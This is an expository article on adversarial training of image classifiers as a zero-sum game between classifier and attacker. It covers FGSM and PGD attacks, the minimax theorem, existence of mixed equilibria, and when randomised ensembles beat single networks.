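# Adversarial training as a zero-sum game: mixed strategies and double-oracle methods

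## The game between a classifier and an attacker

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of labels. An attacker can often make it choose the wrong label by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training aims to make the classifier harder to fool by generating such altered inputs and training the classifier on them. Researchers can model this contest as a two-player zero-sum game because each error counts as a loss for the classifier and an equal gain for the attacker. In such games, both players usually do best by randomising. The classifier can do this with a randomised ensemble, a set of trained networks from which one is drawn at random for each prediction. The double-oracle algorithm finds the networks and their probabilities by adding one best reply at a time to each player's list of options.

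### Adversarial examples and the min-max problem

Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with the first imperceptible image changes that fooled deep networks. Its illustration shows the image classifier AlexNet mistaking a dog for an ostrich. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation based on linear units, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Each input changes by only $\varepsilon$, but the effect on the sum grows with $n$, and an image can have many thousands of inputs.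 They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them.

A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes the attacker may make to an input. These changes form the perturbation set, which usually contains all changes no larger than a budget $\varepsilon$ in a chosen norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit is a rough proxy for whether the changed image looks the same to a person.

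Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which has become the standard definition of adversarial training:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal D$ for the distribution of inputs $x$ with their true labels $y$, $S$ for the perturbation set and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training. If $L$ counts errors (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), the expectation is the adversarial risk, the expected error rate when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input. An error count has no useful gradient, because a small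 change in the weights usually doesn't change it. Developers therefore optimise a surrogate loss instead of the adversarial risk that the theory is about. The surrogate is most often cross-entropy, which rises smoothly as the network assigns less probability to the true label.

The inner problem has no exact solution for a deep network, and attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

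$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each one it projects the result back into the perturbation set, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

It usually starts from a random point inside the set. An attacker with extra time can restart it from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

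FGSM's single step takes little computation, yet on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise one network's error rate to 89.4%. Training on FGSM examples lowered the error rate to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same kind of attack they had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that for large budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to them and shows no robustness against PGD. In game terms, the developer had found a good reply to one of several strategies available to the attacker.

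Training against PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, but the same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a named attack, is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds.

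Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. For a handful of images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations, though they granted that isolated worse points might exist. For the outer problem, they updated the weights using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs, treating those inputs as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximiser is exact. Neither condition holds here, because common network components make the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD only approximates the maximum. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

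### Zero-sum games and von Neumann's theorem

Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that adversarial training can be seen as "learning to play an adversarial game". In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so a single number describes each outcome. Here that number is the risk. The attacker tries to raise it, and "the classifier", meaning whoever trains and deploys the classifier, tries to lower it. If each player has finitely many options, a table $R$ describes the whole game, where $R_{ij}$ is the risk of classifier $i$ under attack $j$.

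A pure strategy is a single choice, one row or one column of the table. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices: $p$ over the rows for the classifier, $q$ over the columns for the attacker. If the players draw independently, the expected risk is

$$p^{\top}Rq=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,q_j\,R_{ij}.$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(p^*,q^*)$ from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

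Now suppose that the classifier has to announce its strategy first. The attacker will pick whatever is worst for that strategy, so the lowest risk that the classifier can guarantee is $\min_p\max_q p^\top Rq$. If the attacker has to announce first, it can guarantee $\max_q\min_p p^\top Rq$. Going first only gives information away, so the second quantity can never exceed the first. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that for finite tables they are equal:

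$$\min_p\max_q\, p^{\top}Rq \;=\; v \;=\; \max_q\min_p\, p^{\top}Rq$$

The number $v$ is the value of the game, the risk when both players play optimally. The minimax theorem is less obvious than it looks. Roth (2026), in *Zero Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem*, writes that Émile Borel proved it for five-by-five tables but believed it was false for larger ones.

*2-Player Zero-Sum Games and the Minimax Theorem* (Etessami, 2026) states the theorem in full. The game has a unique value $v$. There is a $p^*$ that keeps the risk at or below $v$ against every column, and a $q^*$ that keeps it at or above $v$ against every row. The pairs with these two properties are exactly the Nash equilibria, so any optimal $p^*$ forms an equilibrium with any optimal $q^*$, and the players need not guess which equilibrium the other has in mind.

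The proof is short using John Nash's later theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Let $(p^*, q^*)$ be such an equilibrium, with risk $v$. Since $p^*$ is a best reply to $q^*$, every row has a risk of at least $v$ against $q^*$. Since $q^*$ is a best reply to $p^*$, every column yields at most $v$ against $p^*$. The payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, so both bounds also hold for mixtures. That gives $\min\max\le v\le\max\min$, and because $\max\min$ never exceeds $\min\max$, all three are equal. For the same reason that the bounds extend to mixtures, a player who knows the opponent's mixture always has a pure best reply, so an algorithm can build up a mixture by searching for single networks and single attacks.

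For pure strategies the order of play does matter. Roth works through a table with 3 and −1 in the first row and −2 and 1 in the second, in which the row player (here the one who maximises) receives the entry. If that player must name a row first, the best guarantee is −1. If the column player must name a column first, the row player gets 1. Mixing closes the gap. The row player chooses the probability $p$ of the first row so that the opponent's two columns are equally good,

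$$3p-2(1-p)=-p+(1-p),$$

which gives $p=3/7$ and a guaranteed payoff of $1/7$. The column player equalises the two rows in the same way, puts $2/7$ on the first column, and holds the payoff to $1/7$ as well. A coin flip between the rows would have guaranteed only 0, so the probabilities have to be right.

Equalising by hand is awkward for larger tables, because some strategies should get no probability and we don't know in advance which ones. A linear program can find $p$ instead, by minimising $v$ over $p$ and $v$ subject to the constraints that every column has an expected risk of at most $v$ and that $p$ is a probability distribution. Standard software solves this quickly for any table we can write down.

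*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) points out that the defender's equilibrium strategy minimises the greatest loss the attacker can inflict, however the attacker plays. So none of this requires a clever attacker, and one who makes mistakes can only leave the defender better off than $v$.

### Three points on a line

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example to show how mixing can help a classifier. The inputs are points on the real line. Half of the probability is at 0, with label −1. The other half is split evenly between the points −1 and +1, both with label +1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The two classifiers, $f_1(x)=-x-\tfrac12$ and $f_2(x)=x-\tfrac12$, predict the sign of their output, so $f_1$ predicts +1 only when $x<-\tfrac12$, and $f_2$ only when $x>\tfrac12$.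 Without an attacker, each classifier gets one of the two outer points wrong, for a risk of $1/4$.

With an attacker things get much worse. Both outer points can reach 0, where both classifiers answer −1, so the attacker always does well to move them there, and the classifier loses the whole half of the data with label +1. The only real decision concerns the point at 0. At −1 it fools $f_1$ but not $f_2$, and at +1 it fools $f_2$ but not $f_1$. The table of risks is:

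| | Attacker moves the point at 0 to −1 | Attacker moves the point at 0 to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |

If the classifier commits to one row and the attacker then replies, every prediction is wrong, so $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have an adversarial risk of 1 on their own. If the attacker commits to one column first, the classifier picks the row that does better against that column, and the risk is $1/2$.

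Let the classifier use $f_1$ with probability $p$. Moving the middle point left produces a risk of $p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12(1+p)$, and moving it right produces $\tfrac12p+(1-p)=1-\tfrac12p$. Both equal $3/4$ at $p=\tfrac12$. The table is symmetric, so the attacker's optimal strategy is also to choose each move with probability $\tfrac12$, which produces a risk of $3/4$ against either classifier. Neither side can improve on this alone, so the value of the game is $3/4$. The even mixture therefore has an adversarial risk of $3/4$, compared with 1 for either classifier on its own.

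Two conditions sit behind that figure. One is that the attacker knows the probabilities but does not see the draw. Meunier and colleagues build this into their definition of the adversarial risk of a mixture $\mu$, in which the attacker maximises an average over classifiers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{x'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\ell(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Here $x'$ ranges over the points within the budget of $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss. If the attacker could see which classifier was drawn before choosing $x'$, the risk in the example would return to 1.

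The other condition is that $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the only classifiers available. A third classifier that always answers −1 is wrong on exactly the half of the data with label +1, so its risk is $1/2$ under any attack. No classifier, mixed or pure, can guarantee a lower risk, because an attacker can make the two labels impossible to tell apart by moving the outer points to 0 and leaving the middle one alone. The example proves that a mixture of two given classifiers can beat both of them, but not that the best defence for these data is a mixture.

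Whether the attacker needs to randomise also depends on the order of play. Meunier and colleagues show that against any fixed mixture of classifiers there is always an optimal attack that moves each point to a single location, so an attacker who moves second gains nothing by randomising. An attacker who must commit before seeing the classifier does need to randomise, since any fixed choice of left or right would let the classifier limit its loss to $1/2$.

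Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, question whether mixtures are the right model, because practitioners train a network of a fixed structure, not a probability distribution over networks. They model adversarial training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower replies, with the classifier as leader. An equilibrium in pure strategies then exists, and the equilibrium network is the one that adversarial training aims at. This model describes common practice well, but it does not reduce the leader's risk. In the three-point example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the Stackelberg equilibrium has a risk of 1. Whether a developer can keep several networks is a practical matter, and the possible gain from doing so is the difference between the pure and the mixed guarantee.

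### What a strategy is in practice

For neural networks, a row of the table is an architecture together with its trained weights, so two networks with the same architecture but different weights are different pure strategies. A column is a fixed way of perturbing every input. It can be a stored set of perturbations, one for each training image. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) represent the attacker's action this way in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, as an altered copy of the training sample. A column can also be a rule, such as "run PGD against network 3 and use the result", which also covers new images. PGD aimed at whatever classifier is in use has no column of its own, because it depends on the opponent's choice. It is a procedure for finding a good column, which game theorists call a best-response oracle.

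*Game Theory For Adversarial Attacks And Defenses* (Sharma, 2021) gives an example of such a table with real networks. Sharma built PGD perturbations against each of four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence, then tested all four classifiers on all four sets. Each network got between 4% and 32% of images right when the perturbations were made for it, and between 69% and 85% when they were made for one of the others. As in the three-point example, risk is high on the diagonal and lower elsewhere. A classifier that drew one of the four networks at random, with equal probability, would be right about 63% to 68% of the time against each single set.

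That average makes the mixture look more robust than it is, because the table has no column for a perturbation designed to fool all four networks at once. Sharma did build attacks on three networks together, but tested them only on the fourth. A game limited to the strategies found so far, called a restricted game, can have a value quite far from that of the full game. The double-oracle algorithm is designed to find the missing rows and columns.

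The full table is too large to write down. It is still finite, because computers store weights and pixels with finite precision, so von Neumann's theorem applies. The usual mathematical description has real-valued weights and inputs, which make the game infinite, so the existence of an equilibrium needs a separate proof. Each entry in the table is also uncertain, because it is an error rate estimated from a finite sample. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, suggests solving the game on the sample as though the sample were the whole distribution. It then proposes proving that the solution is nearly optimal for the real game, provided that the classifiers come from a family of limited flexibility (finite VC dimension).

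### Earlier games between classifiers and attackers

Researchers modelled classification as a game about a decade before adversarial examples were discovered in deep networks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled a spam filter against a spammer who loses utility with each change to a message. Each player had its own utility function, so the game was not zero-sum, and they judged its Nash equilibria generally intractable because the number of possible actions grows doubly exponentially with the number of features. They instead computed the spammer's best reply to an ordinary filter, then the filter's best reply to that spammer. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly unrealistic, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about it by reverse engineering. Brückner and colleagues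 trace a separate line of worst-case, zero-sum models back to 2002, including classifiers that withstand the deletion of input features. In their own model, the players move simultaneously and have objectives that conflict without being exact opposites, since a fraudster's profit is not simply the negative of an email provider's filtering errors. They proved that a pure equilibrium exists under conditions that include convex losses. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, then let both sides randomise, because they reasoned that a spammer who is unsure of the filter has to alter each message more to get the same number through. They reported a better trade-off between detection and false alarms on handwritten digits, spam and malware. According to Gao and colleagues, most of the early work used linear models, often for spam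 filtering. Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity conditions, and most later authors use probability distributions over strategies to get an equilibrium.

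## Proofs that an equilibrium exists and that mixing can help

When weights and pixels take real values, the game is infinite, so von Neumann's theorem does not cover it. Some infinite games have no equilibrium, not even a mixed one. This game may have no pure equilibrium, but it always has a mixed one, at least approximately. How much the classifier gains from mixing depends on which networks a single perturbation can fool at once, and on which other classifiers the developer could have used instead.

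### No pure equilibrium when attacking has a price

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied classification with two labels, +1 and −1. The classifier can be the sign of any continuous function. For each label, the attacker picks a rule that moves every input with that label by at most $\varepsilon$. They assume that the data have full support, so both labels occur in every region of the input space.

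Without further restrictions, this game can have a pure equilibrium. Their illustration uses two bell curves on a line, one for each label. The attacker shifts both curves towards the boundary by the full budget. The curves end up closer together, but the best boundary between them stays where it was, so neither player wants to change anything. Pinot and colleagues call this equilibrium pathological, because the attacker also moves points when this achieves nothing. They therefore charge the attacker for moving points, which changes the payoff to

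$$R(h,\phi)-\lambda\,\Omega(\phi),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

Here $R(h,\phi)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ under attack $\phi$, and $\Omega$ is either the share of points moved or the average distance moved. The classifier minimises the whole expression and the attacker maximises it, so the game is still zero-sum. Pinot and colleagues proved that this game has no pure equilibrium.

The proof fixes a classifier and considers the attacker's best reply. Moving a point labelled +1 benefits the attacker only if the classifier gets it right and the other side of the boundary is within reach. The attacker moves all such points and leaves the rest in place. This leaves a strip just inside the region where the classifier predicts +1 that contains points labelled −1 but none labelled +1. The classifier already got those −1 points wrong, so the attacker, who is penalized for moving points, had no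 reason to move them. Predicting −1 in the strip would now be more accurate, so the classifier was not a best reply to the attack. The same argument applies to every classifier with a boundary, so no pair of pure strategies can be stable.

The argument does not apply to a classifier without a decision boundary. If one label is so common that always predicting it is optimal even without an attack, then the constant classifier and an attacker who does nothing form a pure equilibrium. The theorem needs an extra condition to exclude this case.

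Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because a different attack becomes optimal as soon as the classifier has adapted to the last one. They also conclude that an attack designed to work on every classifier is always strictly weaker than one tailored to a known classifier. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of an equilibrium alone, because the two attacks could still have equal values if one of the players can approach the optimum without reaching it.

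Their second theorem shows that a mixture can do better than a single classifier $h_1$. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $a$ and otherwise uses a second classifier $h_2$, which gives the opposite answer to $h_1$ in the strip emptied by the best attack on $h_1$. When $\Omega$ is the share of points moved, this mixture has a strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ for any $a<1$ that is larger than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Because $a>1-\lambda$, the probability of using $h_2$ is less than $\lambda$, so the penalty for an attack that fools only $h_2$ exceeds the gain, and the attacker doesn't make it. The mixture also benefits because $h_2$ correctly labels some −1 points in the strip that $h_1$ always gets wrong.

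So the theorem depends heavily on the penalty $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the probability that the theorem allows for $h_2$ shrinks to 0, and the guaranteed gain shrinks with it. The usual attacker faces no penalty and is limited only by the budget, so we need other arguments to find out whether mixing helps against it.

### An equilibrium in mixed strategies

Meunier and colleagues dropped the price and allowed both players to randomise. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over classifiers $\theta$, and let $Q$ be a data distribution that the attacker can produce from the original data. Their main theorem is

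$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

The difference between the two sides is called the duality gap, and the theorem states that it is zero. The loss $\ell$ must be bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Upper semicontinuity means that as a sequence of inputs approaches a limit, the loss may jump up at the limit but not down. For two labels, the error count has this property if the network's output is continuous and a tie counts as an error. The theorem therefore covers ordinary networks with the error count, without a surrogate loss. It also assumes very little about the set of classifiers, which need not be convex or bounded.

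The proof has four steps.

1. **Replace attacks by data distributions.** An attacker who perturbs inputs turns the original distribution $P$ into a new one, $Q$. Meunier and colleagues collect every $Q$ that the attacker can reach by moving probability no further than $\varepsilon$ and leaving labels alone. The attacker may split a point, for example by sending half of its probability left and half right. They then show that the largest expected loss over this collection equals the usual adversarial risk, so the new description does not make the attacker any stronger against a fixed mixture.

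2. **Show that the collection is convex and compact.** Convexity means that any average of two allowed distributions is also allowed. The attacker can produce the average by flipping a coin for each point and following one plan or the other. This is why splitting matters, because the average of "move left" and "move right" is not a rule that sends each point to one place. Compactness means that every sequence of allowed distributions has a subsequence that converges to an allowed one. The budget ensures this. Nearly all of the original data lie in some bounded region, and the attacker can push them out of it by at most $\varepsilon$, so no probability escapes to infinity. If every move in the sequence is at most $\varepsilon$, the same is true in the limit.

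3. **Check the payoff.** The expected loss is an average over $\mu$ and an average over $Q$, so it is linear in each of them separately. It is also upper semicontinuous in $Q$, which follows from the same property of the loss.

4. **Apply Fan's minimax theorem.** This theorem extends von Neumann's to infinite games. It lets us swap the infimum and the maximum if the payoff is linear in both strategies, the maximising player has a convex, compact set of strategies, and the payoff is upper semicontinuous in them. The other player's set only has to be convex, and the set of all distributions over classifiers is convex whatever the classifiers look like.

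This proof uses compactness only on the attacker's side, so it guarantees an optimal attack $Q^*$ but not an optimal mixture of classifiers. For any $\delta>0$, however, there is a mixture whose adversarial risk is within $\delta$ of the value, and this mixture and $Q^*$ together form an approximate equilibrium.

An exact optimum may not exist, as a small example shows. Suppose that half of the data have label −1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 0, while the other half all sit at 2 with label +1. Each classifier outputs +1 above a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and −1 below it. The attacker can move each point by at most 1, so it moves the −1 points up by 1 and the +1 points down to 1. When $t<1$, the only errors are the −1 points that end up above the threshold, so the risk is $(1-t)/2$, which approaches 0 as $t$ approaches 1. At exactly $t=1$, the +1 points land on the threshold and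 all count as errors, so the risk jumps to $1/2$. The value of the game is therefore 0, but no threshold or mixture of thresholds reaches it.

Meunier and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights, which means that it cannot jump up at a limit as it does in the example. Because of ties, the error count is usually not lower semicontinuous. A finite set of classifiers always has an exact equilibrium, since the risk is then a continuous function of finitely many probabilities. This result covers every mixture that a developer can build from a list of trained networks.

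The theorem also shows how much a single classifier can lose by moving first. Once the attacker has committed to $Q$, the classifier gains nothing by mixing, so the value of the game is the same as if the attacker moved first and the classifier responded without mixing. Mixing can therefore remove the whole disadvantage of moving first.

Meunier and colleagues show that this disadvantage is zero when the loss is convex in the weights and the set of allowed weights is convex. They add that this case has limited relevance, because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good surrogate for the error count under attack. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium. Even the attacker's half of the problem is hard, since finding the worst perturbation against a uniform mixture of linear classifiers is NP-hard in general.

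### When two classifiers beat one

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two given classifiers has a lower adversarial risk than either of them. Their result holds for any two classifiers, any number of labels and any closed, bounded perturbation set. It starts from the observation that an attacker can be in only five situations with respect to a given input. Let the mixture use $f_1$ with probability $a$ and $f_2$ with probability $1-a$:

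| What the attacker can do with the input | Share of inputs | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either classifier, but never both with one perturbation | $s$ | $\max(a,1-a)$ |
| Fool both with one perturbation | $b$ | $1$ |
| Fool only $f_1$ | $c_1$ | $a$ |
| Fool only $f_2$ | $c_2$ | $1-a$ |
| Fool neither | the rest | $0$ |

In the first row the attacker has to choose, and picks the classifier with the higher probability. The two classifiers' own adversarial risks are $r_1=s+b+c_1$ and $r_2=s+b+c_2$. The mixture's risk is

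$$r(a)=s\max(a,1-a)+b+c_1a+c_2(1-a).$$

As a function of $a$, this consists of two straight lines that meet at $a=\tfrac12$. To the right of that point the slope is $s+(r_1-r_2)$, and to the left it is $-s+(r_1-r_2)$. If $s>|r_1-r_2|$, the risk falls until $a=\tfrac12$ and rises afterwards, so the even split is the unique best choice. Its risk is

$$r\big(\tfrac12\big)=\tfrac12\,(r_1+r_2-s).$$

Otherwise the developer may as well use the better classifier alone.

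If two networks each have an adversarial risk of 0.5, and on 20% of inputs the attacker can fool either one but not both at once, the even mixture has a risk of $(0.5+0.5-0.2)/2=0.4$. If the risks are instead 0.45 and 0.6, mixing still helps because their difference, 0.15, is below 0.2, and the mixture's risk is 0.425. If the share of such inputs were only 0.1, the even mixture would have a risk of 0.475, and the first network would do better by itself. In the three-point example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, both risks are 1 and the share is $1/2$ (the point at 0), which gives the same mixture risk of $3/4$ as before.

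It may seem strange that the best split is even when one classifier is better than the other. In Roth's table, the row player had to use probabilities of $3/7$ and $4/7$. The difference is that this attacker replies to each input separately after learning the probabilities. On inputs where only one perturbation can succeed at a time, any departure from an even split makes the likelier classifier a better target. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a split of 90 to 10, which Pinot and colleagues had reported as optimal for their trained pair, therefore cannot be the only optimum. (The uneven weights in the theorem of Pinot and colleagues don't contradict this, because their attacker pays for each move.)

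The condition is hard to meet in practice. Perturbations that fool one network often fool another, which puts inputs in the second row of the table instead of the first. Mixing also cannot help if $r_2$ is more than twice $r_1$, because the share $s$ cannot exceed the smaller risk. For example, if the attacker can fool the second network on every input, mixing can help only when the first network's risk is above one half.

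### Limits for larger ensembles

For three classifiers, Dbouk and Shanbhag found that one of ten sets of probabilities is always optimal. Three sets use a single classifier, three split evenly between two, and one splits evenly among all three. The other three give one classifier a probability of $1/2$ and the others $1/4$ each. With more classifiers, the list quickly gets too long to check. But the risk is still a convex function of the probabilities, so a standard descent method can find the optimum if it has an attack that always finds the worst perturbation.

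They also found the lowest risk that any mixture of $M$ classifiers could have, given only their individual risks. With the risks in increasing order, $r_1\le r_2\le\dots\le r_M$, every mixture satisfies

$$\min_{k}\frac{r_k}{k}\;\le\; r(\alpha)\;\le\; r_M,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the probability of classifier $j$.

The upper bound follows from convexity. A randomised ensemble is always at least as robust as its worst member, but an ensemble that averages its members' outputs may not be.

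The lower bound starts from an attacker with modest ambitions, who fools just one classifier on each input, namely the likeliest of those that can be fooled there. This already produces a substantial risk. For given values of $r_j$, it does the least damage when the vulnerable inputs are nested, so that wherever the attacker can fool one classifier, every classifier with a higher risk is vulnerable too. If $\beta_i$ is the largest probability among classifiers $i,\dots,M$, with $r_0=0$ and $\beta_{M+1}=0$, this gives

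$$r(\alpha)\;\ge\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}(r_i-r_{i-1})\,\beta_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{r_i}{i}\cdot i\,(\beta_i-\beta_{i+1}).$$

Each $r_i/i$ is at least $\min_k r_k/k$. The remaining factors $i(\beta_i-\beta_{i+1})$ are nonnegative and add up to $\sum\beta_i$, which is at least $\sum\alpha_i=1$. The whole sum is therefore at least $\min_k r_k/k$.

For two networks with a risk of 0.5 each, the bound is 0.25, and for five such networks it is 0.1. To reach 0.1, the networks would have to be vulnerable on the same half of the inputs, and no perturbation could fool two of them at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that real ensembles have risks well above these bounds. The bound is more useful for ruling out possible improvements. For example, a new member with risk $r_{m+1}$ can lower the bound set by the first $m$ only if $r_{m+1}/(m+1)<r_m/m$, so a network added late has to be nearly as robust as the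 ones before it.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turned the same idea into an exact formula for any mixture, including infinite ones such as a network with random noise added to its weights. For each input, they take the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, and subtract the largest probability that the attacker can fool with one perturbation. They call the result the matching penny gap, after the coin game in which each player must guess the other's choice. Then

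$$\text{risk of the mixture}=\text{average risk of its members}-\text{average matching penny gap}.$$

A mixture therefore beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the amount by which the average member is worse than the best one.

In their first example, all the data sit at one point, and the classifiers are linear with boundaries that just touch the circle of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. The attacker can fool each classifier only at the spot where its boundary touches the circle. Each classifier therefore has a risk of 1, while a mixture spread continuously over all directions has a risk of 0. In the second example, the classifiers have parallel boundaries, like thresholds on a line. Whenever the attacker can fool two of them on the same input, one perturbation fools both, so mixing never helps.

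### The effect of a larger set of classifiers

In the example with touching boundaries, the mixture helps only because the list of classifiers leaves out a simple one. All the data there have the same label, so a classifier that always gives this label also has a risk of 0. The three-point example has the same weakness. A classifier that always gives the same label, whether +1 or −1, has the lowest possible risk there, $1/2$, and beats the even mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$.

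The gain from mixing therefore depends on the set of classifiers as much as on the data. A fairer test is to compare a mixture with every classifier in a natural class, such as the linear classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with four points in the plane in which no linear classifier has an adversarial risk below $1/3$, but an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of $1/4$.

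If the restriction goes away, so does the gain, at least with two labels. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for every mixture of two-label classifiers, some deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk at least as low. They construct it by thresholding. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the mixture answers +1 at $x$, and let $h^{\alpha}$ be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 wherever $h(x)>\alpha$. For an input with label −1, the attacker looks for the nearby point with the largest $h$. Suppose that this largest value is 0.7. The mixture then fails with probability 0.7. The attacker can also fool $h^{\alpha}$ for every $\alpha$ below 0.7, which is 70% of the thresholds. The same bookkeeping works for inputs with label +1. Averaged over all the data, this gives

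$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^{\alpha})\,d\alpha$$

for any mixture of finitely many classifiers, where $R_\varepsilon$ is the adversarial risk. Since the mixture's risk is an average of the risks of deterministic classifiers, at least one of these has a risk no higher than the average.

In the three-point example, the even mixture outputs +1 with probability $1/2$ when $x$ is below $-\tfrac12$ or above $\tfrac12$, and never in between. Thresholds below $1/2$ produce a classifier that outputs +1 on both outer intervals and −1 in the middle. The attacker can fool it on every point, so its risk is 1. Thresholds of $1/2$ and above produce the classifier that always outputs −1, which was missing from the original pair and has risk $1/2$. The mixture's risk is $3/4$, the average of these two risks.

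For an ensemble of networks, $h^{\alpha}$ is a weighted vote that answers +1 if the members answering +1 have a total probability above $\alpha$. With $M$ equally weighted members, there are only $M$ different votes to try. A developer with two labels and enough computing power should therefore prefer the best of these votes to a random draw. However, the vote runs every network for each prediction, while the random draw runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag argue for randomised ensembles mainly because they need less computation.

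Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe sets of two-label classifiers in which no finite mixture beats the best deterministic choice. A set has this property if, for any two of its classifiers, the union and the intersection of the regions where they answer +1 are also the +1 regions of classifiers in the set. The set of all measurable functions, which includes practically any rule one could write down, meets this condition. The set of linear classifiers does not, because the intersection of two half-planes is usually a wedge.

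This agrees with earlier work on equilibria over all measurable classifiers. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog linked the two-label game to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another most efficiently. Pydi and Jog used this link to show that an approximate equilibrium exists in which the classifier plays a pure strategy, and that some deterministic classifier attains the minimum risk.

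Pinot and colleagues found that a mixture could improve on any deterministic classifier, even though they allowed every continuous function. Their result differs from the one above because they penalize the attacker for attacking. Suppose that an attack would fool a mixture with probability 0.1 and carries a penalty of 0.2. The attacker does not attack, and the mixture has no loss on that input. Among the thresholded classifiers, the attacker can fool 10% with certainty, and each of those attacks nets 0.8 after the penalty. Their average loss is 0.08, which is higher than the mixture's, so the argument for replacing the mixture with one of them no longer holds.

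### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, randomising can help even if every possible classifier is available. In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos and co-authors extended the transport approach to several labels, with one distribution to move for each label. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues credit them with a small example in which the best randomised classifier has a strictly lower risk than any deterministic one.

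*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) gives a way to calculate such gaps for finitely many data points. Let $q_v$ be the probability that a classifier answers correctly on data point $v$ under the worst perturbation. If the attacker can move several points with different labels to the same place, the classifier's answer there can be right for only one of them, so their values of $q$ add up to at most 1. Each such group gives one constraint. Maximising the average of $q$ under these constraints is a linear program whose solution gives the lowest risk any randomised classifier can achieve. The dual program gives the attacker's randomised strategy.

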